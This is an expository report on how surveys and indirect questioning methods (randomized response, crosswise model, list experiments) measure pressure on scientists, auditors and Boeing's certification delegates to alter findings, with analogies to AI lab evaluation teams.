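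The FDA rejected the survey as "highly unscientific". A spokeswoman complained of leading questions and pointed out that nobody knew how many of the respondents took part in the agency's scientific decisions. The complaint about wording has some merit. To answer questions containing "inappropriately" and "for non-scientific reasons", scientists had to judge someone else's motive, and a reviewer who lost an honest argument about the evidence might tick "occasionally". The covering text also introduced the sponsors as campaigners for ethics and accountability, which could have hinted at the answers they wanted. But including people who took no part in decisions could have lowered the reported rate of interference as well as raised it, because they had fewer findings for anyone to change.

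The sponsors also asked how managers had reacted to the questionnaire itself, a question that any employer running such a survey could copy. Managers had encouraged 60 respondents to complete it and discouraged 32, while 865 said management hadn't discussed it. The question is an easy way to check whether the managers under suspicion have interfered with the survey, though it misses anyone they persuaded not to reply.

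Fewer people usually report pressure when a survey question is worded more strongly. Science News' *Scientific Interference* reported on a similar survey of 5,500 scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), of whom 29% replied. Some 60% reported some kind of political interference in the previous five years, but only 7%, or 94 people, said they had been "directed" to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information in that time.

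Questions about one's own misconduct follow the same pattern. In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, a meta-analysis of surveys, about 2.0% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data. Among questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the figure was 1.1%. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance, but a lower figure is what one would expect if people avoid applying such words to themselves.

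### Following federal scientists over time

The Union of Concerned Scientists has surveyed federal scientists since 2004, so its series is one of the few that can show changes in reported interference. In 2018 it sent a questionnaire to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) compared the answers from some of these agencies with earlier rounds. Reports of political interference had risen at the EPA and the Fish and Wildlife Service, but not at the FDA or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

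Reports rose at only two of the four agencies, which suggests that something had changed at those two. If federal scientists in general had become more willing to complain, reports should have risen at all four. The change could still have been in staff morale rather than in the number of incidents. An AI lab with evaluation teams in different divisions could make the same kind of comparison if the teams were large enough.

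The tenth round, in September and October 2022, went to 46,616 people at six agencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) reports that 1,828 people, or 3.92%, responded. The response rate at the FDA was 2.11%. Scientists rated how far they agreed that someone had "asked or told" them to leave words out of their scientific work because the words were politically contentious. Overall, 456 people, or 26%, agreed. In answer to another question, 23% reported censoring themselves without explicit instruction.

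The survey offered less secrecy than respondents may have assumed. Each invitation went to a work email address and carried a unique identifier tied to the survey link, so the University of New Hampshire, which ran the survey, could probably have connected answers to people. The survey was therefore confidential, not anonymous, as this report uses those terms. The agencies' leaders also knew about it in advance.

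Scientists at several agencies were far more positive in 2022 than in 2018. At the EPA, the share who thought their office had become more effective over the previous two years rose from 5% to 51%, but the share who said they had been asked to omit contentious words fell only from 37% to 31%. Respondents evidently did not answer every question more favourably just because they were happier, which is some evidence that the question about words is reliable.

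The reported rate of censorship at the FDA rose from 14% to 25%, although the Union of Concerned Scientists described the level as similar in the two years at all six agencies. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since the counts imply a standard error of about three points on the difference. Respondents also don't seem to have been trying to please the sponsor, which otherwise praised the new administration. But with a response rate of 2%, a modest change in who answers can produce an 11-point rise without any change in managers' behavior.

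The organisation also keeps a separate count of "attacks on science", which offers a partial check on its surveys. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Attacks on Science Tracker methodology* (2026) says the count covers political interference in federal science, including potential breaches of scientific integrity such as suppressing, delaying or altering studies. It documented 98 attacks in the eight years of the George W. Bush administration, 19 under Obama and 206 in Trump's first four years. The jump under Trump fits the worse survey results from the EPA and the Fish and Wildlife Service in 2018. The check isn't independent, since the same campaigners compiled both the count and the surveys. An incident also has to become known before anyone can count it, so the count will rarely include a manager quietly asking for a milder sentence.

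A newer survey asked scientists about a wider range of problems. Almost 1,000 of the tens of thousands of scientific society members who received it responded in June 2026, according to the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026). They reported censorship and a reluctance to speak freely after changes in federal policy. The survey covered universities, charities and companies as well as government, so it provides little evidence of how often anyone presses government scientists to change a finding.

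### Requests to statisticians and auditors

Medical researchers often hire a statistician to analyse their data, and the statistician may depend on them for the next contract. In *Researcher Requests for Inappropriate Analysis and Reporting*, Wang, Yan and Katz (2018) asked members of the American Statistical Association who did this work about 18 kinds of improper request. They had piloted the questionnaire in *Identifying bioethical issues in biostatistical consulting*. For each kind, respondents reported how often they had received it in the past five years (never, once, 2–4, 5–9, or 10 or more times) and rated how serious it was.

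The wording is more concrete than in the FDA surveys. One item covered how often someone had wanted the statistician to "falsify the statistical significance (such as p-value) to support a desired result". Another concerned requests to "change data to achieve the desired outcome", and a third, requests to "remove or alter some data records" so that they would better support the hypothesis. Someone softening an AI evaluation might well make the last kind of request, for example by asking an evaluator to drop the test runs in which a model did something dangerous.

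The response rate depends on the denominator. Wang and colleagues described a sample of 522 consulting biostatisticians, of whom 390 (75%) gave usable answers. Shuster and Delcher (2019), in *A Wake-Up Call to Statistical Consultants*, reanalysed the data and divided instead by the 800 members whom the original researchers had asked to take part, which gave a rate of 49%.

Shuster and Delcher made cautious assumptions to estimate how many statisticians had received at least one of the three most serious requests. They treated the 410 people without usable answers as having received none. They took the bottom of each range, so "2–4" became two. Because one conversation could count toward all three items, they used only the highest of a person's three answers, not the sum. Projecting the result to the association's 17,400 members, they estimated with 95% confidence that more than 1,800 had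 received such a request, in more than 3,000 separate episodes over five years.

These assumptions protect the estimate against people who didn't reply, but not against people who misread a request. As Shuster and Delcher point out, a statistician told to remove some records has to guess whether the purpose is to support the hypothesis or correct an error. They also worried that people would misremember how often something had happened, or whether it fell within the five years. Nobody checked the answers against emails or earlier versions of the data. The nearest comparison is with official complaints. The federal Office of Research Integrity received 215 possible misconduct cases in 2017, while the survey implies at least 600 episodes a year among statisticians alone. If the survey is even roughly right, most such requests never reach an investigator.

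The survey also measured requests without requiring the statisticians to say whether they had gone along with them, as BloombergQuint's *No Wonder Scientists Ask Statisticians to Cook the Data* noted. Many of the 1,800 may have refused. Shuster and Delcher recommended that consultants take suspicious requests to an ethics officer instead of settling them alone. This would also produce the records that the survey lacked.

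Internal auditors, who check their own employer's accounts and controls, report even more pressure. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed 494 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, which the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2015. Some 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding. In addition, 49% said they had been told to stay away from a high-risk area, and 32% said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

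The surveys don't show that auditing is three times as bad as drug review, because chief audit executives have usually had long careers in which something could go wrong "at least once", and they deliver bad news to the most powerful people in the company. A junior auditor may never hear about the conversation in which the chief agrees to drop a finding. The head of an AI lab's evaluation team is probably in a similar position, so a survey that reaches only the staff who run the tests could miss much of the pressure. The auditors' answers are also self-reports that nobody checked against draft and final audit reports.

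Audit researchers have also studied premature sign-off, where a "yes" is a confession, and some have compared direct questions with randomized response.

### Boeing's survey and what followed

The most instructive case comes from aircraft engineering, where Boeing asked the right employees about pressure at the right time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. These authorised representatives act for the regulator when they approve a design or an inspection, but Boeing pays and promotes them. Safety evaluators at AI labs have the same conflict of interest, and they usually can't cite a regulator's authority when they refuse to sign off.

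In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published these figures in its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020.

More than a quarter of respondents feared the consequences of making a report, so the survey probably picked up pressure that formal complaints would have missed. As with the auditors, though, the 39% is a share of only those who replied, and people can disagree about which of a manager's demands are "undue".

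The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, four months after the survey. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Before the aircraft carried any passengers, Boeing had evidence that many of the people who certified its products felt pressured. The public learned of the survey in October 2019. The survey does not show that pressure on an authorised representative caused the software flaw, or that a prompt response to the survey would have exposed it.

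In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $1.25 million, alleging among other things that managers in South Carolina had unduly pressured employees who acted for the regulator or had interfered with their work. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners from interfering with such employees. The act also set up an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies like Boeing.

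In 2021 the FAA questioned a sample of 32 Boeing employees with delegated powers, and about a third raised concerns about their independence. Comparing this with the 39% from 2016 doesn't show whether the situation had improved, because the questions, the sample and the organisation asking the questions were all different.

The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised these employees' reporting lines in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed another $3.1 million in penalties for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, according to the agency, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague with delegated powers to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague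 had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

The Boeing survey detected the pressure, but this did not lead to timely protection. Money and new law followed only after the crashes had brought in Congress and the regulator. According to the FAA, the same kind of pressure still returned within three years. An AI lab that surveys its evaluators and keeps the answers to itself would be repeating Boeing's 2016 arrangement.

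A more general questionnaire would have given Boeing less to act on. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA hired the consulting firm Behavioral Science Technology to survey employees about the agency's culture. NASA scored well on teamwork and worst on upward communication and on whether staff felt supported by the organisation. Those results are useful for deciding where to look, since engineers who can't pass bad news upwards are presumably easier to overrule. But a manager can respond to a low communication score with a training course, and the score doesn't measure how many engineers have been asked to change a finding.

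### What the answers can establish

If people mostly hide pressure and seldom invent it, the number who admit to it is a minimum for the true number. The safest way to calculate that minimum is to count everyone who didn't reply as a "no", as Shuster and Delcher did. The table does this for the surveys of government scientists.

| Survey and question | "Yes" among those who answered | People asked | Floor among everyone asked |
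|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug reviewers, 2002: ever pressured to approve a drug despite reservations | 18% (about 72 people) | 846 | 8.5% |
| FDA drug reviewers, 2006: same question | 19% (about 42) | 1,303 | 3.2% |
| FDA scientists, 2006: asked to exclude or alter information or conclusions | 15% (145) | 5,918 | 2.5% |
| EPA scientists: directed to exclude or alter information | 7% (94) | 5,500 | 1.7% |
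| Scientists at six agencies, 2022: asked to omit contentious words | 26% (456) | 46,616 | 1.0% |

The largest of these surveys has the highest rate of reported pressure among those who answered, but the lowest minimum rate for everyone surveyed, because so few people replied. In 2002 the inspector general could say that at least one reviewer in twelve reported pressure. The 2022 survey shows only that at least one scientist in a hundred did, although the true rate is very likely higher. To prove that a problem exists, a high response rate from a small group is more useful than a low one from a huge group. That is encouraging for an AI lab, although each missing reply matters more in a team of thirty.

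The share of people who said yes is a minimum only if they all understood the question and told the truth; otherwise, it may be too high. Honest mistakes are most likely in the surveys that asked people to judge a manager's motives. Almost none of the surveys had an independent record of the same conversations to compare with the answers. AI evaluators leave behind test plans, drafts and logs, so if respondents agreed, a lab could check a sample of reports far more easily than the FDA could in 2002.

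Measuring trends requires a different assumption, that the wording, the mix of respondents and their willingness to answer honestly stay the same. If they do, the reported rate can move with the true rate even when it is far below it. Willingness is the hardest of these to hold constant. Suppose 30% of a team come under pressure every year and half of them say so, giving a reported rate of 15%. The lab then moves the survey to an outside holder, and two-thirds of those affected feel safe enough to answer honestly. The reported rate rises to 20%, although the true rate is still 30%. A manager who expected the change to lower the reported rate would probably think it had failed.

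## Randomized response: letting chance mask each answer

A promise of confidentiality protects an evaluator only as long as people keep it. Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, needs less trust because each evaluator's answer depends partly on a private chance device, so the researcher can't tell what any one "yes" means. The researcher knows the device's odds and can use them to estimate the share of the group that has been pressured.

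### Warner's design

Suppose a survey of 300 evaluators uses two statements that are exact opposites:

- A: "In the past year, I signed off at least one test while required work was unfinished."
- B: "In the past year, I did not sign off any test while required work was unfinished."

Each evaluator rolls a die where nobody else can see it. If she rolls a 1, 2, 3 or 4, she says whether A is true of her, and if she rolls a 5 or 6, she says whether B is true. The survey records her "yes" or "no" but not the roll.

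Let p be the chance of getting statement A, here 2/3, and let π be the true share of evaluators who signed off early. Those who did so say "yes" when they get A, which contributes pπ to the overall share of "yes" answers. Those who didn't say "yes" when they get B, which contributes (1 − p)(1 − π). The expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is therefore

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives Warner's estimate:

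estimated π = (observed λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If 130 of the 300 evaluators say "yes", the observed λ is 0.433. The estimate is (0.433 + 0.667 − 1) / 0.333, or 30%.

The die makes this estimate much less precise. Its variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/[n(2p − 1)²],

where n is the number of respondents. The first term is the variance that a direct question would have if everyone answered honestly, and the second comes entirely from the die. In the example the first term is 0.21/300 and the second is 2/300, almost ten times as large. The standard error is 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the direct question, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 47%. Matching the direct question's precision would take more than 3,000 evaluators, and a team of thirty has no hope of it.

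The masking is also incomplete. Of the 130 evaluators who said "yes", about 60 had signed off early and got statement A, while about 70 had not and got statement B. A manager who read the file could infer a 46% chance that a particular "yes" came from someone who signed off early, compared with 30% for the whole team.

A survey designer can trade some of this protection for precision. With p at 0.9, the standard error falls to 3.4 points, but 79% of the people who say "yes" will have signed off early. With p at one half, everyone is equally likely to say "yes" whatever they have done, so the answers protect people completely but can't be used to estimate how many signed off early.

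### Forced answers, unrelated questions and the crosswise model

Later designs changed what respondents do when chance spares them the sensitive question. One formula covers them all, as Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better* (2018), show. If b is the chance that someone who did the act gives a "yes", and a is the chance that someone who didn't gives one, then

estimated π = (observed λ − a) / (b − a).

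The estimate's standard error equals the standard error of the observed λ divided by the gap between a and b. A narrow gap protects respondents well because guilty and innocent people answer similarly, but it also magnifies random fluctuations in the estimate.

In the forced-answer version, respondents sometimes have to give a fixed answer whatever the truth. Kellogg Insight's *Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2010) describes how Ulf Böckenholt and Peter van der Heijden used this version to survey people receiving disability benefits in the Netherlands. Respondents rolled two electronic dice and had to say "yes" if the total was 2, 3 or 4, say "no" if it was 11 or 12, and answer honestly otherwise. The instructions are simpler than Warner's, but one innocent person in six has to say "yes" to a question about cheating.

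The unrelated-question version avoids this by giving some respondents a harmless question. Höglinger and Jann asked people to think of an acquaintance and take the first digit of that person's house number. Those with a digit from 1 to 5 answered the sensitive question, and the rest answered one about their mother's birthday, such as whether it fell in an even-numbered month. Under Benford's law, low first digits are more common than high ones in many kinds of numbers, so about 78% of people should get the sensitive question. When the researchers asked a separate group for their digit, 78.4% reported one from 1 to 5.

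The crosswise model needs no chance device. Respondents see a sensitive statement and a harmless one, and report only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2021) gives an example from a study of corruption in Costa Rica. The sensitive statement was about willingness to bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket. The harmless one was "My mother was born in October, November, or December", which is true of about a quarter of people. If 65% of respondents answer "same", Warner's formula with p = 0.25 gives (0.65 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 20%. Neither "same" nor "different" sounds like an admission, so a nervous respondent has no obviously safe answer.

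The table compares the versions for 300 honest respondents, 30% of whom did the act.

| Version | Chance device in the example | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance that a "yes" comes from someone who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | 2.6 | 100% |
| Warner | One die, p = 2/3 | 8.6 | 46% |
| Forced answer | Two dice, as in the Dutch benefits survey | 3.8 | 70% |
| Unrelated question | House number, then a birthday question with even odds | 3.5 | 77% |
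| Crosswise | Mother's birth month, true of 25% | 5.7 | 56% (for "different") |

The more precise versions in the table also reveal more about each respondent's true answer. To protect people as well as Warner's die does, a forced-answer survey would have to force more of the answers, and would lose most of its advantage in precision.

### Auditors, accountants and Dutch researchers

Auditing provides the closest parallel to an evaluator's premature sign-off. Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (1997), in *A Comparative-Examination of Auditor Premature Sign-Offs*, asked auditors about the practice both directly and with randomized response. Under randomized response, auditors reported signing off prematurely almost ten times a year on average, and over 78% admitted it at least once. Auditors asked directly reported significantly fewer cases.

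To estimate an average number as well as a share, the researchers used a format that Greenberg and others had published in 1971. In an invented example, each auditor has a 70% chance of having to report how many times they signed off early and a 30% chance of having to report how many films they saw last month. The average number of films is known to be two. If all the answers average 7.6, the films account for 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. The remaining 7.0 is 70% of the average number of early sign-offs, so that average is ten.

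A few people with very high counts can raise an average a lot, so the typical auditor may have done it fewer than ten times. Skipping one of the many small steps in an audit may also be much less serious than signing off an unfinished test for a dangerous ability. The 78% is more informative for a lab because it suggests that the practice was normal among these auditors, though it doesn't measure how many of them had been pressured.

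Gibson and Frakes (1997), in *Truth or Consequences*, compared the two formats among accountants in Washington State. They mailed 800 questionnaires, each describing two ethical problems, and got usable answers from 188 people, or 27% of those whose questionnaires arrived. Half of the questionnaires came with a spinner. The accountant was to answer honestly if the arrow landed on the grey 70% of the circle, and to give the answer printed on the white part if it landed there.

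Of the 37 accountants who answered directly, none admitted to premature sign-off, compared with an estimated 6 of the 34 who used the spinner. For continuing to audit a bank that gave cheap loans to the audit firm's staff, the figures were none of 46 and 10 of 38. For accepting work that the accountant wasn't qualified to do, the gap was smaller (12 of 45 directly, 15 of 38 with the spinner) and could have been due to chance. Gibson and Frakes concluded that accountants conceal most where the professional code allows no excuse.

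That explanation is plausible, but the samples are tiny. The estimate of 6 in 34, or 18%, has a standard error of about 11 points if the white areas called for "yes" and "no" equally often. The accountants' comments do lend the explanation some support. Nobody in the direct group admitted signing off early, but 22% of those who commented on the scenario believed that a fellow accountant would do it.

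The largest survey of this kind covered researchers at Dutch universities and university medical centres. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues describe it in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022). They received 6,813 completed questionnaires from 63,778 invitations, and the response rate was 21% at the eight institutions where they could calculate it. Respondents answered direct questions about 11 less serious practices, such as citing selectively. The survey used randomized response only for the two most serious, fabrication and falsification, because it takes longer to answer.

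The Dutch survey estimated that 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data or results in the previous three years, and that 4.2% had falsified them. An estimated 8.3% had done at least one of the two, compared with roughly 2–3% in earlier surveys of misconduct. But no one in the Dutch survey answered the same two questions directly, so the difference could come from the format, the wording or the people who replied.

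The estimates are also less certain than the size of the survey suggests. The 95% confidence interval for fabrication runs from 2.9% to 5.7%, about three times as wide as a direct question would have given. In the arts and humanities, the estimate for committing either offence (8.4%) is larger than the estimates for fabrication (0.7%) and falsification (6.1%) combined. The true rate for either offence cannot exceed the sum of the two separate rates, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Estimates of rare behaviour are particularly vulnerable to mistakes by innocent people. If 4% of honest researchers misapplied the instructions in a way that counted as an admission, that alone would produce an estimate of about 4%.

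Gopalakrishna and colleagues used randomized response and also had an outside company, the market research firm Kantar Public, hold the data. Kantar sent the invitations and did not store respondents' IP addresses. It gave the researchers an anonymised file only after they had publicly registered their analysis plan. A lab could copy this arrangement with or without randomized response.

### Are the higher figures truer?

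Like most advocates of randomized response, Reckers and colleagues took higher admission rates to mean more honest answers. This is reasonable if false confessions are rare. By this measure, the method does well. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2005 meta-analysis in which randomized response raised the reported prevalence of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average, and a 2021 meta-analysis was also favourable.

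But people who misread the instructions, or tick a box at random to get to the next page, can also raise the estimate without having done anything wrong. A comparison with direct questions can't separate them from people who admit under randomized response what they would deny if asked directly. To do that, researchers need to know what each respondent really did. The 2005 meta-analysis covered over 35 years of research and found only six published studies on sensitive topics that had this information.

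Some of the better evidence still favours randomized response. In 2016 Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro published a survey of people who had voted on an anti-abortion "personhood" measure, for which official results were available. According to Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth*, 65% of the sample had voted against it, but only 40% said so when asked directly. Atsusaka and Stevenson report that randomized response came closer to the true figure than the other indirect formats tested, and with less random error. But official results give only a total, so false admissions could have cancelled out false denials. Voters also had less to fear from a pollster than evaluators have from their employer.

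Blume, Lai and Lim found in a laboratory experiment (*Eliciting private information with noise*) that randomized response increased truth-telling, even when the truth made others think worse of the person telling it. However, their theory allows for many stable outcomes besides honesty. For example, if innocent respondents refuse to say "yes" when the device calls for it, most of the remaining "yes" answers come from guilty people. A "yes" then becomes incriminating, which gives respondents a reason to avoid saying it.

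Höglinger and Jann designed an experiment in which they would know who had misbehaved. They recruited 6,505 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and offered them a $2 bonus for winning a dice game. Some participants predicted a roll privately and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could identify individual cheats in this game, but the researchers could estimate how many there were, because only about one player in six should win. If 500 of 1,200 players claim the bonus when about 200 should have won, about 300 have cheated. Other participants had to roll a six, and the software recorded the roll, so the researchers could identify every cheat. About 25% cheated in the prediction game and about 5% in the recorded one.

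The survey then asked participants whether they had reported their result honestly, using either a direct question or one of three indirect versions. In the prediction game, the direct question, the forced-answer version and the unrelated-question version all gave estimates of dishonest reporting below 5%. The crosswise model gave about 15%, closest to the true 25%. A researcher who had only these totals would have concluded that the crosswise model worked best.

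The individual results were different, however. The crosswise model detected about 28% of the cheats, compared with 10% for the direct question, but it also counted about 11% of honest players as cheats. Among 1,000 players, that means it counted about 70 of the 250 cheats and about 80 of the 750 honest players, so more than half of the people it counted as cheats were honest.

In the game where the software recorded the roll, the crosswise model again counted about 12% of honest players as cheats, and overestimated a true rate of 5% by about 8 points. When asked directly, about 70% of the cheats admitted it, more than under any indirect version, although the differences could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that people answered the direct question honestly because they knew that someone could check, while the indirect versions let them lie undetected. The same may be true at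 an AI lab whose logs show which tests were complete on the day of sign-off. Evaluators who know that the logs exist may have little reason to deny an early sign-off, and masking their answers could make them less honest.

These were online workers playing for $2, with nothing to lose by admitting it. An evaluator has more to lose, which could make the protection more valuable, but if retaliation is a real threat, even an ambiguous "yes" may feel too dangerous. Höglinger and Jann's results are therefore better evidence about how people handle the instructions than about how frightened employees behave. Bursztyn and colleagues collected the studies in which researchers knew the truth about each person, and they also concluded that randomized response performed poorly in many settings.

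### Respondents who ignore the dice

The forced-answer version has the opposite weakness to the crosswise model. In Höglinger and Jann's study, it produced a cheating rate slightly below zero in the game with recorded rolls. A negative estimate can come from chance or from people saying "no" when they should say "yes".

Böckenholt and van der Heijden found a way to detect whether respondents were ignoring the dice in the Dutch benefits survey, which covered 1,760 people in 2002 and 840 in 2004. Each person answered six questions about cheating on disability rules, rolling the dice again for each. Someone who has never cheated has a 5/6 chance of avoiding a forced "yes" on each question, and so about a one-in-three chance of avoiding it on all six. If many more than a third of respondents say "no" to everything, some of them must be ignoring the dice.

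Böckenholt and van der Heijden estimated that about 13% of respondents were protecting themselves in this way. Even a minority of that size can make an estimate much too low. Suppose that 10% of a group have broken a rule and 13% of the group always say "no", whether or not they broke it. With the Dutch dice, the expected estimate falls from 10% to under 6%. When the researchers corrected for these respondents, their estimates of cheating rose by between 6% and 70%, depending on the question. Still, in a related study that asked people directly, they put the share protecting themselves at about 55%, so using the dice seems to have led many people to answer honestly.

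Innocent people may also ignore the dice. In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, John, Vosgerau and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments and found that respondents worried that others would read an innocent "yes" as an admission. In several experiments, randomized response produced lower estimates than direct questions, and some estimates were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely presented it as desirable, because being misread then did respondents no harm. Changing the format to ease the worry about being misread reduced the problem but did not remove it.

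An innocent evaluator might well react the same way. If the die obliges her to say "yes" to "I signed off a test while required work was unfinished", she has to trust every later reader of the file to remember how the survey worked. A manager who sees only a spreadsheet with a "yes" beside her name may not remember that the die could have forced that answer.

In surveys about voting, Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) also found that respondents did not follow the procedure properly. They questioned whether the technique had ever worked as intended.

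Better instructions may not be enough, because people can understand the method and still distrust it. In *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, Coutts and Jann (2008) assigned 2,075 participants to a direct question, a list experiment or randomized response with one of several devices, including coins, banknotes and phone numbers. In every randomized response group, over 79% said they had completely understood the instructions, but under 23% trusted that the method made them fully anonymous.

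Respondents to a later online survey were more confident. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2011) reported that between 57% and 75% thought their answers were protected, with the highest share in a version of the crosswise model. It is easier to believe in some protection than in complete anonymity, which may explain much of the difference. Only 57–66% thought they understood why the method protected them, although over 92% in each group thought they had followed the instructions. The indirect formats took between two and a half and three minutes to answer, compared with 43 seconds for the direct questions, and more people gave up partway through.

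AI evaluators should understand the probability easily, but they may be unusually suspicious of the randomizing device. If they roll a virtual die in a browser on a company laptop, whoever runs the software could record the result. Rolling a real die at home avoids this problem. Höglinger and Jann's forced-answer survey avoided it on a screen. Respondents chose one of twelve numbered boxes in their heads, then clicked a button that revealed the instructions inside all twelve, so the computer never received their choice.

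### Random answers in the crosswise model

The crosswise model gives respondents no safe answer to hide behind, but some of them apparently choose between "same" and "different" without working out which is right. If a share γ of respondents choose at random, half of them pick each answer, and the expected estimate becomes

π + γ(0.5 − π),

as Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024) set out in a draft of *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*. Random answers therefore pull the estimate towards 50%. If 5% of a team have signed off early and 20% of the team answer at random, the estimate will be about 14%, nearly three times the true figure. The same formula makes sense of the dice games. Counting 12% of honest players as cheats is what one would expect if 24% of them had answered at random. That is within the range of 12% to 30% that Atsusaka and Stevenson cite from other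 studies.

Because most misconduct is rare, random answers and honest confessions both raise the estimate. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019) therefore argued in *Pouring water into wine* that the crosswise model's higher figures could not be attributed to honesty alone. A fairer test is to ask about something rare that people like to claim, since greater honesty should then lower the estimate while random answers still raise it. However, a 2023 study that varied both how common a behaviour was and whether it was desirable found that random answering had no substantial effect on the results.

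Researchers have tried several ways to correct for random answers. They can test whether respondents understood the instructions and drop those who fail, but this biases the result if rule-breakers are more or less attentive than other people. They can also ask people whether they answered at random. Between 2% and 19% have admitted it in various studies, but some respondents will presumably deny it or answer that question at random too.

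Atsusaka and Stevenson instead add a second crosswise question about something that nobody has done, such as paying a bribe to get to the top of a waiting list for an organ transplant. Suppose the harmless statement paired with it is true of 25% of people. Then 75% should answer "same" if everyone pays attention, because neither statement is true of them, and 50% should if everyone answers at random. A result of 70% is a fifth of the way from 75% to 50%, so about 20% of respondents are answering at random. Correcting for this would lower an estimate of 20% for the main question to (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 12.5%.

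This correction assumes that people are equally careless on both questions, and it makes the result less precise because the share of random answers must also be estimated. It is also hard to find an act that resembles the sensitive one but that surely nobody has committed. A lab founded after 2010 might use "I signed off a test for this company before 2010", though people may read such an obviously false statement less carefully than a plausible one.

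The newest correction for guessing, described in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026), uses a control question to which the researchers already know each person's answer. Respondents memorise one of five numbers, see a second set of five, and say whether "Did my number reappear?" and "Is the control statement true?" have the same answer. For the control question, either all of the original numbers reappear or none do, so each person has only one right answer. The researchers can then estimate how many people are guessing from the share of wrong answers. Using numbers also avoids birthdays, which respondents may suspect someone can look up.

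Sayed and colleagues applied the method to four surveys of elite athletes about doping, and found that correcting for random answers could substantially reduce the estimated rates of doping. Those rates were also higher among athletes who finished quickly, as one would expect if the fastest were guessing, although dopers might also have hurried. Other athletes took the question seriously but tended to choose "different" because it seemed safer, even though it revealed no more or less than "same". Researchers can detect this habit by splitting the sample in two and reversing the odds of the harmless statement in one half, but that check cannot detect random answering.

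Even the control question, which asked the athletes whether they held a licence or accreditation, drew some wrong answers. All of them had to have one, but sports associations often arrange the paperwork, and some athletes seem not to have known that they were licensed. Their wrong answers looked like guesses, so the researchers had to adjust the method to account for them. A lab would need to ask about something every evaluator is certain to know, such as whether they have ever worked for the company.

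## List experiments: asking only for a count

A list experiment hides a sensitive answer inside a total. Respondents read several statements and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation. According to Blair and colleagues, it has since become by far the most popular indirect format among political scientists.

For an evaluation team, the question might be "How many of these statements are true of your work on this model?", followed by:

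- I talked about the evaluation over a meal.
- I wrote down a test result on paper.
- I did some of my best work early in the morning.
- I did some of my best work late in the evening.
- Someone asked me to soften a finding.

A random half of the evaluators see all five statements, and the other half see only the first four. Suppose 300 evaluators take part. The 150 with the short list report 1.9 true statements on average, and the 150 with the long list report 2.2. Chance decided who saw which list, so the two halves should have had much the same ordinary experiences. The gap between them therefore estimates how many people the fifth statement applies to:

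estimated π = average count on the long list − average count on the short list.

Here that is 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3, or 30%.

If an evaluator with the long list answers "three", a manager who reads the file can't tell whether the request to soften a finding is one of the three. Nobody has to roll a die, and no innocent person has to say "yes" to an accusation. Having to give that false "yes" was the main reason people disobeyed the instructions in randomized response.

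### When the subtraction fails

The calculation assumes that adding the fifth statement does not change how people answer the other four, and that people include it in their count if, and only if, it is true of them. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, repeat an earlier objection that researchers use lists where they expect people to lie, yet the second assumption requires people to answer truthfully.

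A Spanish survey of 1,965 people may have broken both assumptions. In *A Scent of Strategy*, Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024) asked respondents how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The short list contained drug dealers, compulsive gamblers, labour unionists and multimillionaires, and the long list added immigrants. Left-wing respondents who saw the long list gave lower counts on average than those who saw the short one, so the estimated share who felt antipathy towards immigrants was an impossible minus 11%. When asked directly, 5% of left-wing respondents admitted this antipathy.

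Rinken and colleagues suspect that some left-wing respondents lowered their counts by more than one to show that they had nothing against immigrants. The result was significant only at the 90% level, so it may have been chance. But an evaluator who wants to defend the team could do the same, and answer "one" when three of the ordinary statements are true.

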